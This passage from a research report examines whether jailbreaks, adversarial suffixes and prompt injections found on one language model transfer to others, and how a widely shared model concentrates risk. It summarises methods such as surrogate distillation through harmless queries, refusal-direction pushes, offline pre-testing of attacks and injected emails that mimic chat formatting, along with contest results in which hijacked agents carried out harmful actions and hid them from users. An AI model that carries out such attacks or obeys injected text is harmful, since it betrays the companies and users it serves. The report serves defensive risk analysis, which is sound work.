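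These peculiarities may not matter much to an attacker. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run on the same text. The ranking was less stable, as the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a model from a separate run in only 27% of pairs, against 67% when the two models came from the same run. An attacker with a surrogate should therefore expect strong attacks to stay fairly strong, but can't assume that the same attack will work best on the target.

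These models are small (at most a billion parameters), and all had nearly the same safety training. The prompts came from existing collections, whereas an offline search fits attacks closely to one model, so those attacks may depend more on that model's peculiarities.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the inside

So far, "attack" has meant a change to the input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks behave differently when they change a model's representations, or activations, which are the long lists of numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Suppose two models respond to every input in the same way but arrange their representations differently. An input that misleads one will also mislead the other, but making the same change to both models' representations may disrupt one and have no effect on the other.

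The mathematical version starts with a network *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is the representation, a list of *H* numbers, and *w* is the list of weights that turns it into an output. A second network rotates the representation by a matrix *Q* and adjusts its weights to undo the rotation, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any attack on the input therefore has the same effect on both.

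Now let the attacker add a small list of numbers, δ, to the representation itself. The most harmful δ for the first network points along *w*. In the second network the same δ has the effect that *Q*δ would have in the first, so the share of the harm that carries over is

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ

where θ is now the angle between *w* and *Qw*. This is the cosine of Demontis and colleagues again, applied inside the network. For attacks on the input it equals 1, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient. For attacks on the representation it depends entirely on the rotation.

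If the rotation is random, the average size of *R* is close to √(2/(π*H*)). With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of seven or eight billion parameters, that is √(2/12,868), or about 1.2%. This overstates what an attacker can expect, because *R* is negative half the time and averages zero once its sign is counted. The average size halves whenever the number of dimensions quadruples, and the chance of a large *R* falls much faster. By the paper's bound, the probability that *R* reaches 10% in either direction is below three in a billion at 4,096 dimensions.

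The first half of this result is true almost by definition, since two networks that respond identically to every input must respond identically to a malicious one. But real models never compute exactly the same function, and the proof doesn't establish how fast transfer declines as models become less similar. Gupta and colleagues also point out that real models don't differ by a random rotation. The evidence for transfer between real models therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

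The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Alterations to the pictures that were made to attack one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Alterations to a network's internal layers worked on that network but mostly failed on the others. Those made at the first layer transferred a little, possibly because the networks have had less chance to diverge there.

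In one study, researchers optimised soft prompts on each of eight language models. Soft prompts are lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words, so only someone running the model can use them. These prompts overwhelmingly failed on other models with representations of the same length. In earlier work, ordinary text attacks had transferred between language models.

The outcome changed when the models were closely related. The team took one Llama model with three billion parameters and trained it further on three different datasets, saving 13 versions along the way. Soft prompts made for one version consistently worked on others, often equally well, because the light retraining had largely preserved the model's internal representations. The average cosine between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, while for independently developed models it was below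 0.05.

### Why image jailbreaks failed

In 2024 two teams, led by Rylan Schaeffer and Javier Rando, tried to make pictures that would each jailbreak several vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The pictures worked on the models they were made for but hardly at all on others. Schaeffer's team failed to make a picture that worked on other models even when it optimised the picture on eight models at once. This surprised both teams, because attacks on image classifiers and text jailbreaks do transfer between models.

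Gupta and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, think the pictures amounted to attacks on representations. In many vision-language models, one network encodes the picture, and a component called a projector converts the result into numbers that enter the language model alongside the text. These numbers are much like a soft prompt and depend on each model's own projector, whereas the words of a text prompt are the same for every model.

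To support this, they first made text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on the other 14 in a set of 16. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher where the models used the same underlying language model. The choice of vision component made little or no difference. They then compared how the models represented pictures. No two models' representations were similar just after the projector, but those of models with the same language model became similar again in its final layer. Finally, they skipped the projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model, and these attacks did transfer.

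The last result is the most persuasive, because removing the suspected obstacle also removed the failure. But a picture is as much an input as a sentence is, so it would be clearer to say that these models compute similar functions of text and dissimilar functions of pictures. Rando's team also tested models that have no separate projector, and for these Gupta and colleagues can only suggest that the representations differ too. Other researchers have made pictures that transfer, either by using visible content such as written words or by aiming at a single request. The failures involve pictures meant to override a model's instructions in general.

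### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

If geometry matters for attacks on representations, it might also predict which text jailbreaks transfer between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 adversarial inputs, then collected ten responses to each input from every model, more than two million in all. Another model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

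They measured a jailbreak's strength on the model where an attacker might find it by the average of its ten scores. They counted the jailbreak as successful on the target if the highest of its ten scores there was at least 0.5. The choice between average and highest score matters because responses to the same input varied a lot. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a test with a single response can easily miss a jailbreak that works.

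Angell and colleagues measured how alike two models are by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two lists overlapped. Two models score high if the prompts with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other, even if the two models use different numbers internally.

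Across the 380 pairs (counting each direction separately), a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were more alike. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, but no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Strong transfer here means that an attacker can tell in advance which jailbreaks will work, even if most of them fail.

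Similar models tend to have similar makers, training data and safety training, any of which could be the real reason an attack transfers between them. Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation to make models more similar. They sent a target model only harmless questions, 52,000 in all, and trained a surrogate from another model family on the target's answers. The training data also included 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its ability to refuse.

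They did this with three pairs of models. Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since two models in the main study rarely scored above 0.5. Most of the increase came early in training. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate worked better on the target after this training. This held for both the fixed collection and new attacks that the researchers optimised on the surrogate, whatever strength threshold they set. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give their size in the text.

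Distillation can therefore improve transfer, even when it uses only harmless answers. It is less certain that the added similarity causes the improvement. Transfer didn't follow the same curve as similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. Training on another model's answers could also improve transfer by passing on that model's style, knowledge or way of interpreting instructions. Three pairs, each trained once, are also a small sample.

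An attacker would need only about 78 accounts to ask 52,000 questions, at the average of 670 exchanges per account in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. None of the questions would be harmful, so a filter for harmful requests would miss them, and the provider would have to recognise that its model was being copied.

### A push away from refusal

Similarity between models can't explain why one jailbreak transfers to other models and another, found on the same model, does not. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in how attacks change a model's activations. An adversarial suffix is a short, usually nonsensical string that a gradient search finds and the attacker adds to the end of a request. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models,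 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other requests.

Ball and colleagues relied on an earlier discovery about how models refuse. Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones gives a direction inside the model. Adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less. They call it the refusal direction and measured how far each suffix pushed a request away from it.

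The push was the best overall predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request. In an analysis of the push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one had a weak effect, always multiplying the odds by less than two. A suffix found for one kind of harmful request may therefore work on an unrelated kind. In a joint analysis, the push had the largest effect in three of the four models. In the fourth, Vicuna, it mattered more how strongly the request activated refusal in the first place.

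The researchers also changed the search to reward a larger push. On one Llama model, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations (1.4% to 2.1%). This supports a causal link, but this was the best result from six settings, and two of the others did worse than the unmodified search.

Nearly all of this concerns transfer between requests within one model, and the evidence on transfer between models is thin. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama to find any pattern. Attacks made on the better-defended model seemed to transfer more often, but one pair of models can't establish a rule.

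### What each explanation predicts

Most of these explanations can be true together, since they describe different things: the slope of the loss, the training data, the internal geometry and the attack itself. They imply different strategies for an attacker, and different results would count against each one.

| Explanation | What an attacker should use | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
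| Aligned gradients | A simple, stable surrogate whose gradients match the target's | Small alterations that transfer between models with unrelated gradients |
| Shared fragile features | A surrogate trained on similar data, whatever its design | Models that rely on the same fragile features but fail on different attacks |
| Input against representation | Text, unless the target is a close relative of the surrogate | Attacks on activations that transfer between models with unrelated geometry |
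| Similar representations | A surrogate distilled from the target | Highly similar models with weak transfer |
| Push away from refusal | The suffix with the strongest push | Suffixes with a weak push that spread widely |

Gupta and colleagues say that text attacks can transfer between models without aligned representations, while Angell and colleagues find that text jailbreaks transfer more predictably when representations are similar. These claims seem to conflict mostly because the two papers measure similarity differently. Gupta's cosine similarity is high only if two models use the same coordinates. Angell's measure is based on which prompts lie close together, and this doesn't change when all the points are rotated. The two rotated networks in Gupta's proof would therefore get a perfect score on Angell's measure, which would correctly predict that text attacks transfer between them.

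Researchers disagree about how much of a model's weakness is specific to that model. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are "not idiosyncratic quirks of individual safety-tuned models" and exploit something that models have in common. However, the distinctive pattern that Chang and colleagues found in each training run looks very much like a set of quirks. Both can be right about different attacks. A jailbreak strong enough to work on almost any model depends little on quirks, while one that barely succeeds on the surrogate may depend entirely on them. This would also explain why Angell and colleagues needed both the strength of the jailbreak and the similarity of the models to predict transfer.

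If each of the 1,000 companies lightly retrains the same downloaded model on its own documents, all the explanations predict that one attack will work on most of the resulting models. Even attacks on activations, which hardly ever transfer otherwise, transferred among the 13 Llama versions. Suppose instead that the model's developer trains a second version from scratch on the same data and gives it to half the companies. The fragile-features theory predicts that this will give little protection. Chang's results suggest that it would stop some attacks from working and change which one works best, but that the strongest would be only slightly less successful.

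Some researchers believe that as models grow, their internal representations converge, even when different companies build them from different data. Gupta and Angell both draw on this idea, known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it is right, universal image jailbreaks should begin to transfer between models that resist them now, and companies that chose separate models for diversity would see those models gradually become more alike, even if the companies shared nothing.

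## How often do attacks transfer, and when do they fail?

Published transfer rates for language models range from 0% to 90%. Part of this variation comes from how similar the target is to the attacker's model. The target may be the same model with different instructions, another model from the same developer, or a model from a different developer. The rest of the variation comes from how researchers choose attacks and count successes.

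### The same model in another deployment

An attacker who has downloaded the model the 1,000 companies share still has to guess how each company has set it up. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found that a wrong guess can even strengthen an attack. They used three methods to make jailbreaks for seven small open-weight models that had no standing instructions. They then tried the same jailbreaks on each model with instructions describing each of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one personality made the jailbreaks succeed more often.

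The table shows the results for LAA, a method that uses a model's next-token probabilities to refine a jailbreak. Each figure is a share of 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Success without instructions | Lowest and highest with a personality | Average over the five personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10% to 58% | 28% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6% to 38% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72% to 84% | 77% |
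| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38% to 86% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90% to 96% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 92% to 100% | 97% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94% to 98% | 96% |

The last three models failed almost regardless of their instructions. For some of the Llama models, though, results on a bare copy were a poor predictor of results on a copy with instructions. Someone who tried LAA on a bare Llama-2-7B would probably have given up on it, but it succeeded on 58% of requests once the model was instructed to be conscientious. The same instructions raised the success rate of one of the other methods by only 4 points and didn't raise the third's at all. Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. On Llama-2-13B, telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised LAA's success rate from 14% to 64%, while telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it to 4%.

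These models date from 2023 and 2024, and few companies give their email software a personality. But if larger models behave similarly, one exploit will work against an unpredictable share of the 1,000 companies, and a harmless instruction about tone could make a company vulnerable.

Some companies also tell the model not to obey text inside emails. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) replayed messages from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people tried to hijack an AI email assistant whose instructions included two such warnings. The replays targeted gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that the contestants had never attacked. In a sample of 256 replays, 7.0% succeeded with the warnings and 25.4% without them. Either warning alone worked nearly as well as both. However, the contestants had no chance to adapt their messages to this model, and the adaptive searches of Nasr and colleagues could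 defeat such warnings.

Filters also work against some attacks and not others. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, tested a safety classifier called LlamaGuard in front of Llama-3-8B. The classifier cut the success rate of LLM-Adaptive (another name for LAA) to zero but made no difference to PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, two methods in which a language model writes the jailbreaks.

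An agent's tools matter mainly for prompt injections, because the injected instruction has to be something the agent can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios ranging from sorting email to fixing code. A single template accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Some of these attacks differed by only a sentence or a few words, but a message copied unchanged into another scenario might well have failed. An attacker could automate these edits for 1,000 companies if they knew which tools each company's agent had.

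When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. The repeat rate for Claude and GPT models was 50% or more, about the same as for several weaker models. Transfer rates should therefore be compared with the repeat rate on the original model. If an attack works 60% of the time on its original model and 45% of the time on another, transfer reduces its success rate by only a quarter.

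### A relative of the model

Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a spring 2025 contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar patterns of failure, and so did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted both this contest and the 2026 one, with support from AISI and several AI developers.

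The same effect appeared weakly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break, and attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded on it only 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is in the same model family, were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time.

A new generation of models can remove much of the shared weakness. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on 15 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The difference somewhat overstates the improvement, because some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

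A company that only retrains a downloaded model on its own documents should expect a smaller change, as with the closely related Llama versions that Gupta and colleagues tested.

### An unrelated model

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) made transfer between language models a prominent concern. Its method, GCG, uses gradients to search for adversarial suffixes, and suffixes found on open models also worked on hosted ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade et al., 2024) disputed how general this was, reporting that such suffixes transferred poorly and inconsistently among open models.

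Results on newer targets mostly support Meade. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) improved on GCG and used their method to optimise a single string on Vicuna, a small open model from 2023. They then added the string to harmful requests to four hosted models.

| Target | GCG string | TAO-Attack string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4% | 6% |
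| Gemini 2 Flash | 0% | 4% |

Even the newest of these targets came out in early 2025. The test also favoured the attack, because it included the 25 requests that the researchers had used to optimise the string. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also somewhat related to Vicuna, whose developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

Xu, Hu and colleagues compared 13 jailbreak methods. They developed attacks on four models and tried them on three others (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). LLM-Adaptive transferred best, succeeding 43% of the time on average, and CipherChat worst, at 4%. Some of the pairs averaged were related, such as two Llama models, and all the targets were fairly small open-weight models. When the researchers used LLM-Adaptive directly on stronger hosted models, it succeeded 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max.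 The 43% average is therefore a poor guide to the danger for a company that uses one of those hosted models.

Whether an attack transfers depends largely on whether it is an optimised string or a strategy. A search picks the tokens in an optimised string for their exact effect on one model's calculations, so changing a few words can ruin it. LLM-Adaptive combines such a string with a prompt. A strategy is a way of presenting a request, such as disguising it as part of a harmless task, and can be worded in many ways. ReNeLLM, which relies on disguise, succeeded 80% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 69% on o1-mini, but never on Qwen2.5-Max. ActorBreaker, which works towards its aim over several turns of conversation, succeeded between 25% and 80% of the time on all ten models in the main test. The researchers generated these attacks afresh for each model, so the strategy carried over, not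 the exact text.

Russinovich's replays, by contrast, used exact texts. Some LLMail-Inject contestants had sent the same email to two different models under the same defence. Emails that worked on one model also worked on the other in 14.3% of cases (44 of 307). The rate varied from 4.5% to 38.9% depending on the defence, and contestants chose which emails to resend, so this isn't a clean measurement. Russinovich then took every email that had fully succeeded in the contest and replayed each one on gpt-oss-20b. About 6% worked (128 of 2,052).

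Nearly all the emails that worked imitated the formatting of the conversation, so the model treated a stranger's text as a message from its user or as part of its own activity. Emails written to slip past detectors transferred only about 0.4% of the time. Their writers had focused on defeating filters that the new target didn't have.

### Attacks found on robust models

In both contests, attacks that broke robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but attacks that broke weak models seldom worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues report these rates for their collection.

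| Attacks that had worked on | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, above 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern among agents that browse the web. Prompt injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, with the highest rate, 90%, on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The average transfer rate was 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, which resists injections less well.

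Some of this asymmetry is just arithmetic. Suppose researchers try the same 100 attacks on two models. Ten break the robust model, 50 break the weak one, and nine break both. Transfer from the robust model to the weak one is then 9/10, or 90%, and transfer in the other direction is 9/50, or 18%. If *R* attacks break the robust model, *W* break the weak one and *B* break both, then

(*B*/*R*) ÷ (*B*/*W*) = *W*/*R*

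The two rates differ by the same factor however much the models have in common, because the overlap *B* cancels out. If the models' failures were unrelated, about five attacks would break both by chance, and the rates would be 50% and 10%.

To tell whether attacks that broke a robust model are stronger, we have to compare them with other attacks on the same target. Gemini 3 Pro failed against 16% of the whole collection of attacks, but against at least 44% of those that had broken Opus 4.5. Easier scenarios may also contribute to this difference. Nobody broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the contest's 37 main scenarios, so the attacks that did break it probably come from scenarios that are easier for attackers on any model.

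This pattern is a problem for attackers who want to search offline. The most robust models in the contest were hosted ones, which an attacker can't download. The open-weight models were generally less robust, and attacks on one of them, Qwen3 VL, almost never worked on the best Claude models. At a 1% transfer rate, an attacker would have to send about 100 such attacks to expect one to work, which would give up much of the secrecy of searching offline.

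### Claims about frontier models

Some claims about transfer between developers have less evidence behind them than the contest results do. In September 2025 a safety researcher noticed that a prompt written to generate training data for a monitoring system could also work as a universal jailbreak. The researcher took two or three hours to get the prompt working reliably on one model. Within about three days it had worked, without retuning, on three of the four frontier models the researcher tried.

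That first check was informal, but the researcher later published tests of a refined version of the prompt on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. With reasoning switched off, the DeepSeek models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with nearly all the requests. Newer Claude models complied with none. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, complied almost every time with reasoning off, and its successor, K3, complied about 20% of the time. The researcher withheld the prompt for safety reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

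In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that, in CyberScoop's words, "transferred straight to frontier systems". If this still happens, an attacker doesn't need a robust model to search against. But the podcast's published summary doesn't name the models or give any success rates. The result may also be old, because the description fits the 2023 GCG paper, which Fredrikson co-wrote. The contest that Gray Swan hosted is evidence against such easy transfer to the most robust models of late 2025.

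### Why reported rates differ

How success is judged can change the measured rate several times over. In one of Russinovich's tests, a search broke an undefended model in all 18 cases if any obedience to the planted instruction counted, but in only 3 if the model had to deliver the attacker's exact content. The 2026 contest usually required an agent to carry out the harmful action and conceal it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but did both in only 8.5%.

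The number of attempts matters just as much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single attack from its collection made models misbehave in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. The single-attack rate is a better guide to what one email would do, and the ten-attack rate is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do if nobody intervened.

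Ratios can also mislead when an attack rarely succeeds on the source model. Xu, Hu and colleagues divide each method's success rate on the target by its success rate on the source. DrAttack has the highest ratio, 2.6, though its attacks transferred only 11% of the time. In the main test, it succeeded on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the sources, just 2.5% of the time, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. The researchers also suggest that ratios can exceed 1 because a prompt developed against a model with strong safeguards may fail there but still work on a model with weaker ones.

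Transfer rates are also higher when a target's settings make it easier to attack. Most models in the 2026 contest ran with reasoning switched off. The collected attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

Selection probably has the largest effect. Contestants succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 45% of the collected attacks worked on it, because every attack in the collection had already worked somewhere. The 45% is therefore not the chance that a new attack will succeed, but it is still informative, since an attacker with a private copy of the model also discards failed attacks before sending any.

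Russinovich's replays show that testing attacks on one model first can greatly raise their success rate on another, even when the models are unrelated. Of 1,537 emails replayed on Qwen3-30B, 7.6% worked. Of the 105 that had worked on gpt-oss-20b, 62 (59%) also worked on Qwen3-30B. An attacker who first tested every email on gpt-oss-20b, which is free, could have sent Qwen3-30B only those 105 emails and kept more than half of the successes. Both models are open-weight and faced the same email scenario without added filters, so the gain against a well-defended hosted model could be much smaller.

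## How does sharing a model change the size of the damage?

A transfer rate describes one attack and one target. Total damage also depends on how many targets fail together, and sharing a model can change that number even if each company's own risk stays the same.

### The same average, a different spread

If each of the 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of a successful attack in a given year, the expected number of victims is 10 whether or not they share a model, because averages add whether or not the events are linked. If the companies run unrelated models and a successful attack on one makes no other more likely, between 4 and 17 companies are victims in about 98% of years. If they share one model and an exploit works everywhere, all the damage falls in one year out of a hundred, as in the earlier example.

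Most real populations fall between these extremes. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which here is

√( *N* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) )

where *N* is the number of companies, *p* is each one's chance of a break, and ρ is the correlation between what happens to any two of them. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3 victims, and with complete correlation it is about 99. A correlation of only 0.01 already raises it to 10, and 0.1 raises it to 32. Companies that use different models with a few flaws in common can therefore have much worse bad years than the average suggests.

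The spread determines how much money an insurer must hold in reserve. Suppose one insurer promises each of the 1,000 companies $1 million after a break. It should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year, whether or not the companies share a model. If the models are unrelated, a reserve of $20 million will cover more than 99.8% of years. But the insurer needs $1 billion to avoid bankruptcy in a year when a model shared by all the companies is broken.

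In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. The insurer WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim that results from the use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that such linked losses are hard to model with existing methods, as Bolivar reported in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. A report that Kalinich co-wrote for AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, though Insurance Business's *Insurers face hidden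 AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. All these firms profit from concern about risk, and they have accidental failures in mind as well as attacks, but the losses add up the same way in both cases.

Whether a victim is worse off when others are hit at the same time depends on the kind of harm. A company that loses confidential documents is hardly worse off because 999 others lost theirs on the same day, but a hospital that has to turn patients away is much worse off if neighbouring hospitals have to do the same.

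### How attackers respond

So far the 1% has been a fixed number, like the chance of a storm. But attackers choose their targets. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal who wants money:

*value* = (*profit per victim* × *number of victims*) − *cost of finding and building the exploit*

If a search costs $50,000 and each victim yields $1,000, the attacker breaks even at 50 victims and can make a profit of $950,000 when all 1,000 companies use the same model. If the exploit works on only 30% of a model's users, the model needs about 167 users for the attacker to break even.

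Sharing therefore raises the average as well as the spread. Companies with unique models might face only the few attackers who want something other than money, and have a 0.1% chance of a break each year. A shared model that is worth $950,000 to attack might have a 5% chance. The average would then be 1 victim a year with unique models and 50 with a shared one. (These percentages are invented, and they leave out any extra protection that the shared model gets.)

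Using a few different models instead of one does not change the attacker's decision much. If the 1,000 companies divide evenly among three unrelated models, each model has about 333 users and is still worth $283,000 to attack. Attackers would probably attack all three, so the average number of victims would hardly fall, although the worst single event would be only a third as large. To make every search unprofitable, the companies would need more than 20 models with fewer than 50 users each.

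Carlini and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. They expect language models to erode this protection by making searches cheaper. At $500 per search, attacking even a model with a single user would make a profit of $500. AISI's automated searches, described earlier, cost $330 and $210, although AISI was trying to defeat safeguards, not steal documents. If searches become cheap enough, having an unusual model will no longer keep criminals away, but it will still prevent one search from working against everybody.

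Cheap language models can also raise the profit per victim. An attacker who receives stolen documents from 1,000 companies still has to find the valuable ones, and there are too many for a person to read. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers have therefore had to choose between hitting many victims crudely and studying one closely. To test whether this is changing, they had a language model look for passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. It found over 600, about twice as many as a conventional scanner, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. The cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100 for the whole collection, compared with $1.50 for the scanner. That was in May 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

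The $50,000 in the example is only an illustration. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by a factor of a million.

Calculations of this kind have had one public test. In 2008 the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used game theory to work out when criminals would start to attack Apple's Mac computers. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) gives an example from this work. If Macs have 4% of the market and stop 80% of attacks, and Windows has 85% of the market, attackers will concentrate on Windows unless it stops more than 99% of attacks. O'Donnell predicted that Macs would become worth attacking at a market share of 16%. *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*, a post by Sparrowvsrevolution on the technology site Slashdot, says mass attacks arrived in about 2012,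 when the share was 11%. O'Donnell said they may have come at a lower share than he predicted because Windows antivirus programs were better than the model assumed.

That explanation is plausible, because the threshold is sensitive to how many attacks Windows antivirus stops. In the simplest version of the model, Macs have no antivirus and every other computer runs Windows. A threshold of 16% then implies that Windows antivirus stops about 81% of attacks, and a threshold of 11% implies about 88%. The prediction got the direction right and the size roughly right, which is fairly good for such a crude model, but this is a single case and the explanation was supplied afterwards.

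### The risk that each buyer adds for others

If popularity attracts attackers, a company that adopts a popular model makes it slightly more dangerous for everyone else who uses it. The computer scientist Edward Felten made this point about software in *Monoculture*, a February 2004 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker that is now on the website of Princeton's CITP. He called the extra risk of using a common product the "monoculture penalty". Buyers consider their own penalty but have no reason to consider what they add to other people's, so they are too eager to buy the popular product. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality.

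When a company decides to use a shared model, the expected loss it imposes on other users can be large. Suppose a break costs each user $1 million, and the yearly chance of a break rises by 0.001 percentage points with every company that uses the model, reaching 1% at 1,000 companies. The last company to join accepts an expected loss of $10,000 a year. It also adds $10 to the expected yearly loss of each of the 999 others, or $9,990 in total. It therefore bears only about half the cost of its decision. This share depends on the assumption that the chance of a break rises in proportion to the number of users. If popularity had no effect on the chance of an attack, this externality would disappear.

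Felten wrote that common products also suffered more damage because computer worms spread faster among similar machines. Something similar could happen with AI assistants that email one another. Suppose a planted message makes an assistant forward it to 20 contacts. If 4% of those contacts use the same model, each hijacked assistant hijacks 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If 40% use it, each one hijacks eight others on average, and the number of victims grows until something stops it. The outbreak therefore keeps growing only if the share of contacts using the model is above a certain threshold.

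Felten left open the possibility that the benefits of compatibility outweigh the security risks of monoculture. Compatibility is a weaker reason to share an AI model than it was to share an operating system, because companies can exchange email even if different models read it. They are more likely to choose the same model because it is the best or the cheapest. One reader of the post objected that diversity in nature helps some members of a species survive, whereas the goal in computing is the best overall security. The objection is fair where losses simply add up, but not where people depend on the survivors, as patients of a closed hospital depend on the hospitals still open.

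Felten hoped that an economist would model the incentives of buyers, producers and attackers, and Arce later built a model of this kind. Two platforms compete, users choose between them, and attackers choose which to attack. In equilibrium, neither platform is a better target than the other, and this gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = √( *v*₂ / *v*₁ )

where *s* is the first platform's market share and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the chances that an attack on each platform succeeds. A platform with 80% of the market has four times its rival's share, so it can keep that lead only if attacks on it succeed one-sixteenth as often.

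The square root comes from counting market share twice in the attacker's payoff, once as the chance that a user is on the platform and once as the size of the gain from a successful attack. If market share counted only once, the leader's vulnerability would have to be a quarter of its rival's instead of a sixteenth. Either way, a popular platform or AI model has to be much more secure than an unpopular one just to be an equally poor target.

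### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

The calculations above treat models as either identical or unrelated. Most companies choose from models that differ but may share some flaws, and the usual measurements don't show how serious this overlap is. If attackers can break all six models in a group, the success rate against each is 100%, whether one attack works on all six or each model requires a different attack.

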